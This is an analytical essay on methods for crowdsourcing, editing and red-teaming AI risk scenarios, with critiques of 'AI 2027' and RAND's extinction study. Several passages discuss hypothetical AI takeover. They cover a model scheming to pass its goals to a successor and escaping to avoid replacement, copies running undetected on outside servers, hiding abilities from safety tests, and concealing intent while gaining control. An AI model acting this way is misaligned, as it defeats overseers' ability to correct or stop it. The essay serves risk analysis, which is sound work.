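One MMOWGLI game was about AI. The Office of Naval Research's *Crowdsourced Collaboration* (2017) announced a week of play from 27 March 2017 on the singularity, usually understood as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The office hoped to recruit more than 1,000 players. Eric Gulovsen, its director of disruptive technology, said in a statement carried by IBTimes UK's *The Singularity* that the singularity was visible on the horizon, but not what lay beyond it. He wanted people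 of all backgrounds to help design a navy for the world after the singularity. As in Superstruct, the organisers had settled the most disputable assumption before play began, in this case that the singularity would happen.

The organisers also extracted the ideas from the players' cards. In its call for players, the U.S. Navy said that the Office of Naval Research and other parts of the service would consider the best ideas for adoption. Two papers on the game followed in 2018. Gulovsen and Rebecca Law, the lead designer of MMOWGLI games, co-wrote *Maritime Singularity Implications Using Game-based Crowdsourcing* (Gulovsen, Jensen and colleagues, 2018). Law also wrote *The Design for Maritime Singularity* with two colleagues (Largent, Jensen and Law, 2018). People who commissioned or designed a game are not the ideal judges of whether its players thought of anything new, although it made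 sense for the organisers to read the cards because they knew them best.

Academic researchers have made the process of summarising many stories easier to inspect. In a 2023 study, Kieslich and colleagues recruited 156 residents of the European Union, 52 each from news consumers, content creators and technology developers, and analysed responses from 119. Each person wrote a story of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news environment in five years' time, with a main character from the writer's own group. The researchers asked for creative, specific, believable and plausible stories, and paid a £2 bonus for those they judged to be in the top 10%. They then sorted the harms in the stories into ten themes, such as labour, security and well-being, and 50 specific types.

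Fifty types from 119 short stories is decent evidence that separate writers can widen coverage. As with CFG's scenarios, the stories can't show how likely the harms are, because the instructions asked only for risks or negative impacts.

### What happens to unusual ideas

*NPS researchers challenge citizen scientists to 'Change the Game'* (Stewart, 2014) reports that Don Brutzman, the principal investigator on MMOWGLI, said the platform was meant to bring "outlier" ideas to the surface. This is a good reason to invite thousands of people. An idea that occurs to one person in 500 has about a 2% chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰) of occurring to anyone on a team of ten, and about an 86% chance of occurring to at least one of 1,000 independent contributors. But whoever reads the contributions still has to select the idea, and a summary of what most people wrote will leave it out.

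Language models seem to have the same difficulty when writing the stories. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, asked GPT-4 to write ten scenarios for each of the ten themes from the 2023 study. Trustworthiness was the only theme for which the model covered every type of harm the human writers had come up with. For well-being, nine of the ten scenarios dealt with mental harm, two with addiction, two with damage to reputation, and none with physical harm. Coverage was much better when the researchers named each of the 50 types in the prompt.

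The comparison is slightly biased against GPT-4, because the researchers measured it against a list of harms drawn from the human stories. The human stories therefore cover the whole list, while harms that appeared only in the model's answers wouldn't count. The model was also from early 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, asking one model a hundred times clearly isn't the same as asking a hundred people. Repeated answers from one model tend to return to its most typical ones, so a maintainer who used a model to produce "diverse critics" of a scenario could get the same critic many times over.

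The rest of the 2024 study tested how people judge such stories. GPT-4 wrote three scenarios for each type of harm, set in the United States in 2029, and rewrote each one as if a transparency rule from the EU's AI Act were in force. The researchers discarded 33 of the 150 pairs after checking them, which removed 11 types of harm. They then had 234 people rate the remaining stories for severity, plausibility, the number of people affected and the effect on vulnerable groups. The raters found the stories largely plausible. They saw the rule as effective against harms to labour and well-being but largely ineffective against harms to social cohesion and security.

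These ratings are weaker evidence about the rule than they seem, because GPT-4's rewrite of the story already specified how well the rule worked. If a label on AI-generated articles saved a journalist's job in the rewrite, readers would naturally rate the harm as less severe. The same people also read both versions, so they could have guessed that the second was meant to be better. Barnett and colleagues present the method as a cheap first step before experiments or pilot schemes, which seems about right.

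The successor study relies even less on human judges. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, wanted to compare combinations of the policies that members of the public had proposed after reading the earlier scenarios. Political manipulation alone drew 31 proposals, which gives 2³¹, or just over two billion, combinations. Volunteers could not read that many stories, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the best-scoring combinations, mixes them and tries again. A language model rewrote the scenarios for each combination it tried, and a model fitted to ordinary people's earlier ratings scored the results. The harm-reduction score gave a weight of 0.65 to the fall in severity and 0.35 to the fall in the number of people affected. The search also took into account each proposal's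 popularity with the public and its cost, as estimated by the research team.

The search discarded any combination whose scenario scored below 3 out of 5 for plausibility, which happened less than 0.1% of the time. Perhaps almost all the stories were believable, but a check that rejects so few doesn't amount to a realism critique. The score measures how believable the story seems overall, whereas a security engineer usually objects to one step in a scenario. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their scores track perceived harm, not actual harm, and that language models are better at averages and norms than at the behaviour of particular groups in particular contexts. This is a weakness for catastrophe scenarios, because much of the plot can depend on what one unusual company or official does.

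### Why edits can't be averaged

Averaging can make a crowd more accurate than most of its members, but only under certain conditions. Suppose 100 people guess the year in which an AI model will first copy itself to outside servers without permission, and the error in each guess has a standard deviation of 10 years. If the errors are independent and centred on the right answer, the early guesses tend to cancel out the late ones, and the error of the average has a standard deviation of 10/√100, or one year.

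Suppose they have all read the same forecasts, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The standard deviation of the average becomes 10 × √(0.2 + 0.8/100), or about 4.6 years. The average of a hundred guesses is then about as accurate as the average of five independent ones. A million guesses would lower the standard deviation only to 4.5 years, because averaging reduces only the errors that people don't share.

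Seeing other people's answers makes this worse. In an experiment with 144 people, Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked factual questions over five rounds and let some participants see others' answers. The estimates moved closer together without becoming correspondingly more accurate, and people became more confident. An editor of a shared scenario is even more exposed to others' answers, because the draft already gives a year for the escape and the editor has to start from it.

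A wiki shows the latest edit, not an average of its readers' views. Suppose a draft gives a date of 2029, and nine readers would privately have said 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2033, 2038 and 2045. Their median is 2030, and most of them leave 2029 alone because it's close enough. The reader who thinks 2045 changes the date, and nobody bothers to change it back. Someone who looks at the page later sees 2045, which nine people have apparently reviewed and accepted. The edit history doesn't help much, because it doesn't record the readers who agreed with the draft.

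People can average the probabilities and dates they attach to stories, but they can't average whole stories. The 119 writers in the news study worked separately, so their stories were far more independent than edits to a wiki. They weren't completely independent, because Kieslich and colleagues gave everyone the same briefing on what generative AI can do and where it fails, including its problems with accuracy, attribution and bias. If inaccurate articles are central to many of the stories, part of that agreement may come from the briefing.

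Finding errors, on the other hand, requires people to read what others have written. For example, someone has to see both a June emergency order and a July release to notice that they contradict each other. To get both accurate estimates and good criticism, organizers should ask people for their own dates and stories before showing them the draft, keep those answers, and then let them argue over the text. Kokotajlo's three-hour writing exercises already follow roughly this order.

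## Which assumptions a written scenario exposes

Many of the objections a reader could raise to a scenario don't affect its outcome. In *AI 2027*, J. D. Vance wins the 2028 election, though both endings would probably look much the same under another president. But if the scenario's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research is wrong, everything from early 2027 onward happens at a different time or not at all.

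Around 1990, James Dewar and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed assumption-based planning, a method for telling important assumptions from unimportant ones, while working for the US Army. Dewar later wrote a book about it. In this method, an assumption is a claim about the future that a plan relies on. It is load-bearing if its failure would force the planners to change the plan significantly, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail during the period the plan covers. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable.

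Suppose an army plans to ship its tanks through a particular port and assumes the port will be open. The assumption is load-bearing if the army has no other port, and vulnerable if an enemy could mine the harbour in the next few years. News that the enemy has bought naval mines would be a signpost.

To test whether a scenario's ending depends on an assumption, an editor can replace the assumption with its opposite, keep everything that happened earlier, and continue the story from there. If the people and AI systems in the story still reach the same ending while pursuing the same aims, the ending doesn't depend on that assumption.

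Whether a scenario needs an assumption depends on which outcome counts as its ending. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, an AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. Human extinction in the story depends on that weapon, but the loss of human control doesn't. Lifland told AXRP that the point of no return comes in late 2027, so the AI would still be in control without the weapon. A forum post, *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, suggests that it could have ignored the humans once they were harmless, and Lifland himself thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone.

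The story also assumes that Agent-4 can give its successor the goals it wants, although humans failed to do this with Agent-4. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why this should be easier for an AI. Lifland answered that Agent-4 puts perhaps a thousand times as much thought into the problem as human researchers could, and deliberately slows its other research to gain time. Passing on existing goals might also be easier than installing new ones. If Agent-4 couldn't do it, a model with different goals would soon replace it, and Lifland thinks this might be the strongest reason for an AI to escape. An escape would turn the slow takeover inside the company into a public emergency, so the plot depends on this assumption.

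Negating one assumption at a time can miss some that matter. Suppose a company has two reasons not to slow down, a Chinese rival and an American one. Removing either rival leaves the other as a reason to continue, so neither seems necessary to the plot, but the company may stop if both are removed. Ten assumptions make 45 pairs, and testing them all would take a lot of rewriting, so editors would do best to start with pairs that serve the same purpose in the plot.

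### What critics disputed in *AI 2027*

Some critics of *AI 2027* thought that too many of its actors were passive. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI gains enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. Yet *AI 2027* expects cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. A world with such good medicine could presumably also improve its defences against a biological weapon. The scenario's bioweapon step therefore assumes both that the AI can make the weapon and that nobody uses several years of rapid progress to prepare for one.

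*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* raises a smaller case of passivity, arguing that Agent-2 is so expensive to run that an escaped copy would fit on only a few servers, whose administrators would surely notice it. One commenter replied that OpenBrain has about 15% of the world's AI computing power and could run roughly a million copies, so each copy needs only about one ten-millionth of the world's total. Many servers have that much computing power, including some at universities.

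That is a good answer to the claim that few servers are suitable, but a weaker one to the claim about the administrators, because a copy on a server barely large enough to run it would use nearly all of the server's capacity, and the owner would probably notice. The commenter accepted that an escaping model would sometimes get caught. This doesn't affect the main plot, since Agent-2 never escapes.

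One objection to the story is that it leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In July 2027 of the story, OpenBrain releases a cheaper model that is very hard to trick into giving dangerous help. Terrorists can't get much use out of it as long as it stays on OpenBrain's servers. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* questioned why having their own copy would help them. Commenters pointed out that people with a copy of a model can retrain it, and that researchers have repeatedly removed the safeguards from downloadable models this way. So the terrorists are harmless only if they can't download a comparable model. A writer who added such a model would have to explain what the terrorists did with it, but could also give it to the people defending against them.

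The story also merges several companies into one. OpenBrain stands for whichever American company is ahead, and no American rival comes close. *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’* objects that smaller competitors and secretive start-ups often catch up with a market leader. A commenter replied that OpenBrain is dominant by definition. But a company could fit that definition with a lead of only a week, and the plot needs a lead of months.

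Lifland has largely conceded this objection. He told AXRP that when the team started writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed it would stay ahead. By the time they were close to publishing, the race looked tighter, but a change would have had "ripple effects throughout the whole scenario", so they left it. He now thinks a close race is more likely, and that they could have foreseen it. OpenAI had led mainly because it started using large amounts of computing power earlier, and no single company was going to keep most of the world's supply. The distribution of computing power would therefore have been a useful indicator of how close the race would be.

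A close race would change several parts of the story. Companies would keep their best models private for less time, so the public would have a better idea of what AI could do. They would race each other as well as China, which could make them less careful. But no single company could easily take control of the country, and some of the AI systems might be aligned while others weren't.

A closer race would also affect Agent-4's decision to stay at OpenBrain, where it can gain influence over the government. Filan pointed out that with three equally good companies, Agent-4 might get the attention of only a third of the government. Lifland replied that officials might still pick a favourite. He added that rivals' AI systems could help look for an escaped model, so a closer race could make escape less attractive too. Steven Veld, who worked with the team, wrote a separate scenario with several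 competing AIs.

Speeds and delays are harder to judge, because critics often agree that an event could happen and disagree only about when. In the scenario's early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* calls this plausible but too fast, and asks why the figure isn't 10%. It argues that the difficulty of deciding what to build usually holds software companies back, so faster coding helps less than one might expect. The post would also move the date when most of OpenBrain's staff become useless from June 2027 to decades later. A commenter asked why decades rather than years or centuries, and the post gives no real answer. Organisational friction is a good reason to expect a delay, but it isn't enough to estimate the delay's length.

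Other timing errors are easy to find and fix. In late July, the story mentions polished video games that took only a month to make with a model OpenBrain had released earlier that month. The post points out that a month hadn't passed since the release. Moving the games to August would solve this without changing anything else.

A delay can also be too long. Filan asked why an AI that becomes superintelligent at the end of 2027 waits until 2030 to kill everyone. Lifland said the AI waits until it has enough robots and factories to keep itself running without humans, and that it loses little by waiting because it is already in control. He also said the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing.

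The most common complaint about the scenario's institutions is that they act too quickly or too sensibly. In October 2027 of *AI 2027*, the White House sets up an oversight committee, which votes on whether to slow down. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* doubts that the White House could identify a problem, gather ten people and complete a vote within a month. But the White House has moved this fast before. President Kennedy learned about Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, gathered advisers the same day, and announced a naval blockade on 22 October. His advisers had photographs of the missiles, though, while the evidence against Agent-4 is much more ambiguous. An editor who wanted to defend the scene would need to explain why officials take that evidence seriously so soon.

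### Errors outside the story

A careful reader of the whole *AI 2027* scenario could still miss the faults that titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, found in June 2025. The faults were in the technical supplement's timelines model, which simulates when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of the model's two methods used the "time horizon" measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The model started with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. In the version given 45% of the weight, each later doubling took 10% less time than the previous one.

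These times add up to a finite total even if there are infinitely many doublings:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, even before the model allows for AI speeding up research. The formula doesn't include the initial time horizon of 15 minutes, so an AI that could only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite time horizon on the same date. This is why critics said the model gave early dates almost regardless of its starting point.

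AI Futures Project defended the general shape of its time-horizon curve in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025). The team argued that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on its time horizon, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. They also said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should make the first doubling slower, because doublings are supposed to get easier as AI becomes more capable.

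I would expect many critics to accept both points and still distrust the date, because it is so sensitive to the 10%.

If each doubling instead took 5% less time than the one before, the total would be 4.5 / 0.05, or 90 months, twice as long. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose the original figure crudely, because it seemed roughly reasonable.

Titotal also found a bug. In the model, AI already made research 1.1 times as fast, and this multiplier rose to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. For the halfway value, the code took their geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply this method only to the extra speed, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, so the halfway value should have been 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. Titotal noticed the problem by running the model backwards, which gave multipliers below 1 for earlier years, as if AI had slowed researchers down. Fixing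 this bug alone delayed the median date by nine months.

Another error made the modeled progress too fast. Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast that the model treated a doubling of research productivity as a doubling of the rate of progress. It did not include the extra work that later discoveries take because researchers tend to make the easy ones first.

The presentation also misled people about what the model did. The team had published a graph of rising time horizons that came from a simplified curve, not from the model. AI Futures Project later discovered that this curve had a bug of its own, apologised, and added curves from the real model. The second forecasting method seemed to rely on a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but it used adjusted dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. The team agreed that its explanation had been unclear and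 rewrote it, but denied misrepresenting the code.

The team paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. With Lifland's settings, their corrections and a few smaller ones moved the simpler method's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The team still rejects most of titotal's criticisms and argues that an imperfect model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. It has added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

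These corrections don't refute the story, partly because the story didn't come from the model. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines work came fairly late and led to few changes in the story. The team used the model mainly to explain why it considered 2027 plausible. A 30% chance is still high enough to take seriously, but it is much weaker support than 55%.

Even readers with access to the code could still miss the model's faults. *The practical value of flawed models* describes its author's brief experiments with the simulation. He distrusted the faster-than-exponential curve and set its probability to almost zero, but he missed many of the other problems that titotal found. Titotal had checked what the model implied about the past and what happened with absurd inputs, and neither test requires judging whether the story is realistic.

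### A scenario in three rounds of edits

The following invented scenario describes how people might gradually lose control of an institution:

> In 2028, a national benefits agency adopts an AI system to recommend who should receive disability payments. By 2029, the agency's caseworkers approve nearly all of the recommendations. In 2030, the agency stops hiring caseworkers. In 2031, the legislature lets the system write the rules for its own audits. In 2032, a new minister orders the agency to assess mental illness differently, but nobody left there knows how to carry out the order. From then on, the system decides what happens, regardless of the policies ministers announce.

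In the first round, one editor asks why the caseworkers would stop checking the recommendations. The writer adds a rule that caseworkers must give written reasons only when they overrule the system. There is some evidence for this behaviour. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that people who rely on automated systems often miss the systems' errors, especially when they have other work to do. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple training doesn't prevent it.

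Another editor points out that people who lose their payments would appeal. The writer has many of them win, but the agency pays those people and changes nothing else until a court intervenes in 2033. Something similar happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated calculations to claim that people on benefits owed the government money. Tribunal members ruled against the method from 2017, but the government didn't appeal, so the question took longer to reach a higher court. The scheme continued until late 2019, when the Federal Court declared one of the debts unlawful. The case supports a delay of a few years but doesn't show that an agency could ignore the courts forever.

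In the second round, an editor checks the dates. If a tenth of the caseworkers leave each year after hiring stops in 2030, then 0.9², or 81%, remain in 2032, so plenty of people would still know how to carry out the minister's order. The share doesn't fall below a third until 2041, when it is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%, so the writer moves the order to that year. Someone else doubts that a legislature would let the system write its own audit rules. The writer adds an independent auditor, who finds nothing wrong because the auditor uses an AI from the same supplier.

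The new date creates a problem in the third round. Several elections would take place between 2030 and 2041, so the writer has to explain why no earlier minister tried to change the rules. The writer answers that all of the earlier ministers happened to like the system's decisions. The last objection is that the minister could bring back the old procedure and rehire retired caseworkers. The writer then adds a fire that destroys the manuals and has the retired caseworkers refuse to return.

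| Round | Assumption | Objection | Change made | Evidence, or added to save the plot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caseworkers approve nearly everything | They would notice mistakes | They must give reasons only when they overrule the system | Evidence that people check automated systems too little, though not for this particular rule |
| 1 | Nobody outside the agency interferes | Claimants would appeal | Appeals succeed, but the agency changes nothing until 2033 | Evidence for the delay, from Robodebt |
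| 2 | The agency loses its expertise in two years | 81% of caseworkers would remain | The order moves from 2032 to 2041 | A calculation, with a departure rate that staffing records could confirm |
| 2 | The system writes its own audit rules | A legislature wouldn't allow this | An independent auditor uses the same supplier's AI and finds nothing | Added to save the plot |
| 3 | No minister gives an order before 2041 | Several governments would have had the chance | Every earlier minister likes the system's decisions | Added to save the plot |
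| 3 | The agency can't return to the old procedure | It could rehire people | A fire destroys the manuals, and retired caseworkers refuse to return | Added to save the plot |

The changes in the last three rows are possible, since fires happen and several ministers in a row could like the same system. But the writer included them only to make the ending work, and each one makes the whole story less likely. Philosophers of science call this kind of repair ad hoc. One way to recognise it is to ask whether it explains anything else in the story. The fire explains only why the minister fails, while the rule about written reasons also helps explain why so many appeals succeed, because it leads caseworkers to let mistakes through.

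A highly persuasive AI is an especially convenient way to repair a plot, because it can explain almost any strange decision. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the president uses emergency powers to shut down the AGI projects of five of OpenBrain's American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* called this odd but suggested that AI might be manipulating some of the people involved. Editors who accept that explanation should ask why the AI didn't also manipulate people in scenes where doing so would have spoiled the plot.

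The benefits scenario doesn't survive without its last three repairs. Suppose a minister gives the order in 2034. About 66% of the caseworkers are still there, and they can carry it out, though perhaps slowly. A version that keeps only the better-supported changes might look like this:

> In 2028, a national benefits agency adopts an AI system to recommend who should receive disability payments. Its caseworkers must give written reasons only when they overrule the system, and by 2029 they rarely overrule it. In 2030, the agency stops hiring caseworkers. Many people win appeals, but the agency doesn't correct the system until a court orders it to in 2033. In 2034, a new minister changes how the agency assesses mental illness. The remaining caseworkers need a year to make the change, and many payments arrive late during that time. Later ministers can still change the rules, but they remember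 the delays and rarely try.

People now keep control of the agency, but using that control would mean a year of delays. The final sentence still needs evidence, since a determined minister might accept those delays. But someone could investigate the claim by looking at how governments responded after other difficult administrative reforms.

### What the editors take for granted

In their six objections, the editors never asked whether the system's decisions differed from what the ministers wanted. If they didn't differ, the original ending would describe ordinary delegation, and the ministers would have nothing to regain. The editors had joined a project about losing control to AI, so they argued about how that would happen and didn't ask why the system would resist.

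Dewar was particularly concerned about assumptions that planners don't know they are making. These assumptions are hard to find in a scenario because the text often doesn't state them. Even when it does, readers who share them have little reason to challenge them.

Misalignment is the clearest example in *AI 2027*. The race ending depends on it, since an aligned AI with the same power would have no reason to kill everyone. When Filan asked on AXRP how the team had decided that the AI would be misaligned, Lifland said it was probably "the median view of our team going in". The team listed various goals an AI might have, and he recalled giving the one they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. But they had no model of how likely alignment was to succeed comparable to their timelines model, and Lifland said he was generally confused about the question. He also said the title had helped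 to focus readers on dates more than the team had expected.

People with different views can expose such assumptions. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* accepts that AI may become slightly smarter than the best humans and much faster, but considers it highly speculative that AI will become vastly smarter in every domain. The post points out that developers have mostly trained language models to imitate human experts, and have no data from superhuman ones. A commenter replied that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, wasn't just a faster version of him. AlphaGo is good evidence that AI can surpass human skill in a game with clear rules and a definite winner, but much weaker evidence about diplomacy or persuasion, where an AI can't practice millions of times and learn whether each attempt succeeded.

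## How to red-team a risk narrative

Narrative red-teaming is an attempt to break a risk narrative by finding the step at which it fails. It differs from ordinary editing, in which the editor accepts the text and wants to improve it. The benefits scenario was edited in this ordinary way for three rounds, with the editors raising problems and the writer repairing them. A red-teamer who finds a weak step doesn't have to suggest a better one, and the writer must either answer the objection or give up the ending.

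The term "red team" comes from Cold War exercises in which one team played the Soviet Union. In AI, red-teaming usually means trying to make a model behave harmfully, for instance by tricking a chatbot into helping with a crime. Testers learn what an existing system does, and others can repeat the attempt. People who red-team a narrative have only a text about a system that may not exist yet, so they produce arguments instead of test results. The two activities can still help each other. For example, if a story depends on a model hiding its abilities during safety tests, model testers can check whether today's models ever do that.

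### Looking for someone who would stop it

The most direct test is to go through the story in order and ask who would want to stop each step, what they could see, and what they could do before the next step. The red team looks for the earliest step that a competent defender would stop, because nothing after it would happen as written.

Suppose an AI system at a trading firm secretly moves $200 million to its own accounts in March and uses the money to hire people in April. The firm's accountants would probably notice the missing money when they next compared their records with the bank's. The red team can stop there, since it no longer matters whether anyone would work for an anonymous employer. The writer could reduce the theft to $20,000, which might escape notice but wouldn't be enough to hire many people.

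The defender should be competent but not perfect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received several detailed complaints about the financier Bernard Madoff between 1992 and 2008 and never uncovered his fraud, so a writer can plausibly have a regulator miss something. It is less plausible that the regulator, the bank, the auditors and the firm's own staff would all miss the same $200 million in one month.

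RAND applied this kind of test to human extinction in its May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity, and then tried to describe one. They asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

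They also used a very strict standard, under which the collapse of civilisation didn't count. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

The team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. It found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. It couldn't determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule them out. According to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team considered large enough climate manipulation a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

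Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, but not completely out of the question. A sceptical team that set out to show that no such scenario exists found one that may qualify, depending on how strictly one reads "conclusively". This is less reassuring than the claim in the magazine's subtitle that a little maths shows extinction "wouldn't be that easy".

The team also identified four things an AI would need to do on any of these pathways. It would have to aim to cause extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep itself running after people were gone. This list is arguably more useful than the three verdicts, because readers can apply it to stories that RAND never considered.

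The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, objected to the whole design. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), it pointed out that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It also argued that an AI doesn't need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, which had 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's population. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means it chose.

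The Dutch example shows that conquest can require few deaths, but it doesn't show that conquest is easy. Germany had already invaded with a large army and was threatening to bomb other cities. In the following months, German bombing killed more than 40,000 people in Britain, which did not surrender. To force a surrender as Germany did in the Netherlands, an AI would need some equivalent of that army.

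The point about control weakens one of RAND's four requirements, since an AI that nobody can stop no longer needs to hide. But it would still have had to hide, or otherwise avoid being stopped, while it was gaining control, so the hard part of the story comes earlier. When a reader asked for a concrete example of a strategy that RAND had missed, the reply was that whoever controls a population can do anything to it, and that an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plan. That may be true, but it gives a red team no specific step to examine.

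### Hiring people to imagine the threat

Vermeer's team had to both invent attacks and find the obstacles to them, and sceptics may not be the best people to invent attacks. France's Ministry of the Armed Forces divided these jobs in Red Team Défense, a programme it ran with Université PSL in Paris from 2019 to 2023. Around ten science-fiction writers and artists imagined threats France might face between 2030 and 2060. Scientists and military specialists checked whether the threats were credible, and the armed forces considered how they might respond.

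One published scenario has a floating nation of pirates. In another, people live in separate virtual realities, and the army has to evacuate a city after a biological attack while its inhabitants can't agree on what is happening. A planner who began with existing enemies and weapons might have missed the evacuation problem, because it comes from how civilians live.

The ministry understandably kept some of the scenarios secret so as not to give enemies ideas, but this means outsiders can't tell how often the specialists rejected a threat or how much they changed the stories. The programme is therefore stronger evidence that fiction writers can supply unfamiliar scenarios than that the specialists' checks worked. Open editing also risks giving enemies ideas, because a group that publishes every attack and every defence helps attackers as well as defenders.

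### Playing the actors

One writer normally decides what everyone in a scenario does, and can make the president hesitate if the plot depends on it. This is harder with live players, because the person playing the president may not want to hesitate.

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (2011) tested whether role-play predicts decisions better than careful thought does. They gave people descriptions of nine real conflicts and asked them to predict what the parties had decided. Students who thought about each party's role were right 33% of the time, and naval postgraduate students, who counted as experts, were right 31% of the time. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. When groups of students took the roles and negotiated with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

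This is good evidence for using live players when a scenario depends on a dispute between governments or companies. However, the conflicts were real, and the researchers gave participants a short list of possible decisions. Nobody can provide such a list for the first year of superintelligence. Also, a person playing a superintelligent AI can use only plans a person would think of.

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about AI that came out of research at the University of Cambridge. Teams play governments and AI companies, choose policies and research projects, and see the results over several rounds. Facilitators decide what happens when the teams' plans conflict. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) described what the facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Races between the teams were destabilising. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled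 to maintain them, and cybersecurity repeatedly affected who was ahead.

A red team could use these observations to challenge a story in which two rivals sign a treaty and then obey it. But the observations come from the facilitators' experience, not from a controlled comparison, and the facilitators also apply the rules. If the rules reward the team that builds powerful AI first, the players will probably race. Having 43 games doesn't help much, because they could all share the same mistake. A red team would learn more by changing that rule and checking whether the players still race.

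### Assuming the worst and explaining it

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and works out why. The psychologist Gary Klein made the technique popular in 2007. Collins describes the procedure in *The premortem*. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone works alone to write down possible reasons, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager uses it to strengthen the plan.

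Klein's examples include a military project to build planning software for air campaigns. During the premortem, someone who had been silent until then said that the algorithms wouldn't run well on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this, but had been reluctant to mention it.

Participants can run a premortem on a catastrophe scenario in two ways. If they assume that an AI has taken control and explain how, they may find routes that the writer missed. If they assume that the AI in the story tried and failed, they have to explain who stopped it. The second version challenges the story directly, and people who believe in the risk may find it easier than answering whether they have doubts.

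Much of the technique's reputation rests on a number that people often misquote. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%, citing a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. But as Collins explains, people in that experiment gave about 30% more reasons when they treated the event as certain. The experiment didn't measure whether the reasons were any good.

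The claim became stronger as others repeated it. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health-care study, restated it as a 30% improvement in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. A writer relying on that version might think premortems help people predict AI catastrophes, which nobody has shown.

Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others did a premortem. Senior faculty members scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both.

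The plan was based on a real project that had run into serious problems its managers hadn't foreseen, and the premortem teams were also better at identifying those problems. This result is much more relevant to a scenario red team, because the researchers could compare the teams' ideas with what had actually happened.

Premortems may also help with simpler tasks. *Improving Planning*, a master's thesis by Peabody (2017), studied 52 army cadets who completed six short field exercises in teams and used a premortem for half of the exercises. In a similar trial, *Premortem light* found that teams made better plans and fewer errors with a shortened premortem than with their usual method, and took no longer overall. Contractors at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects. They were enthusiastic about the method, but they had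 used it for years and so were less neutral judges than outsiders would be. Their group, EFCOG, published the review as an example of best practice.

Other experiments measured confidence, which is less useful. In a 2010 study by Veinott and colleagues, 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu pandemic. According to Collins, the premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons did. That would be an improvement only if the students had been too confident in the plan.

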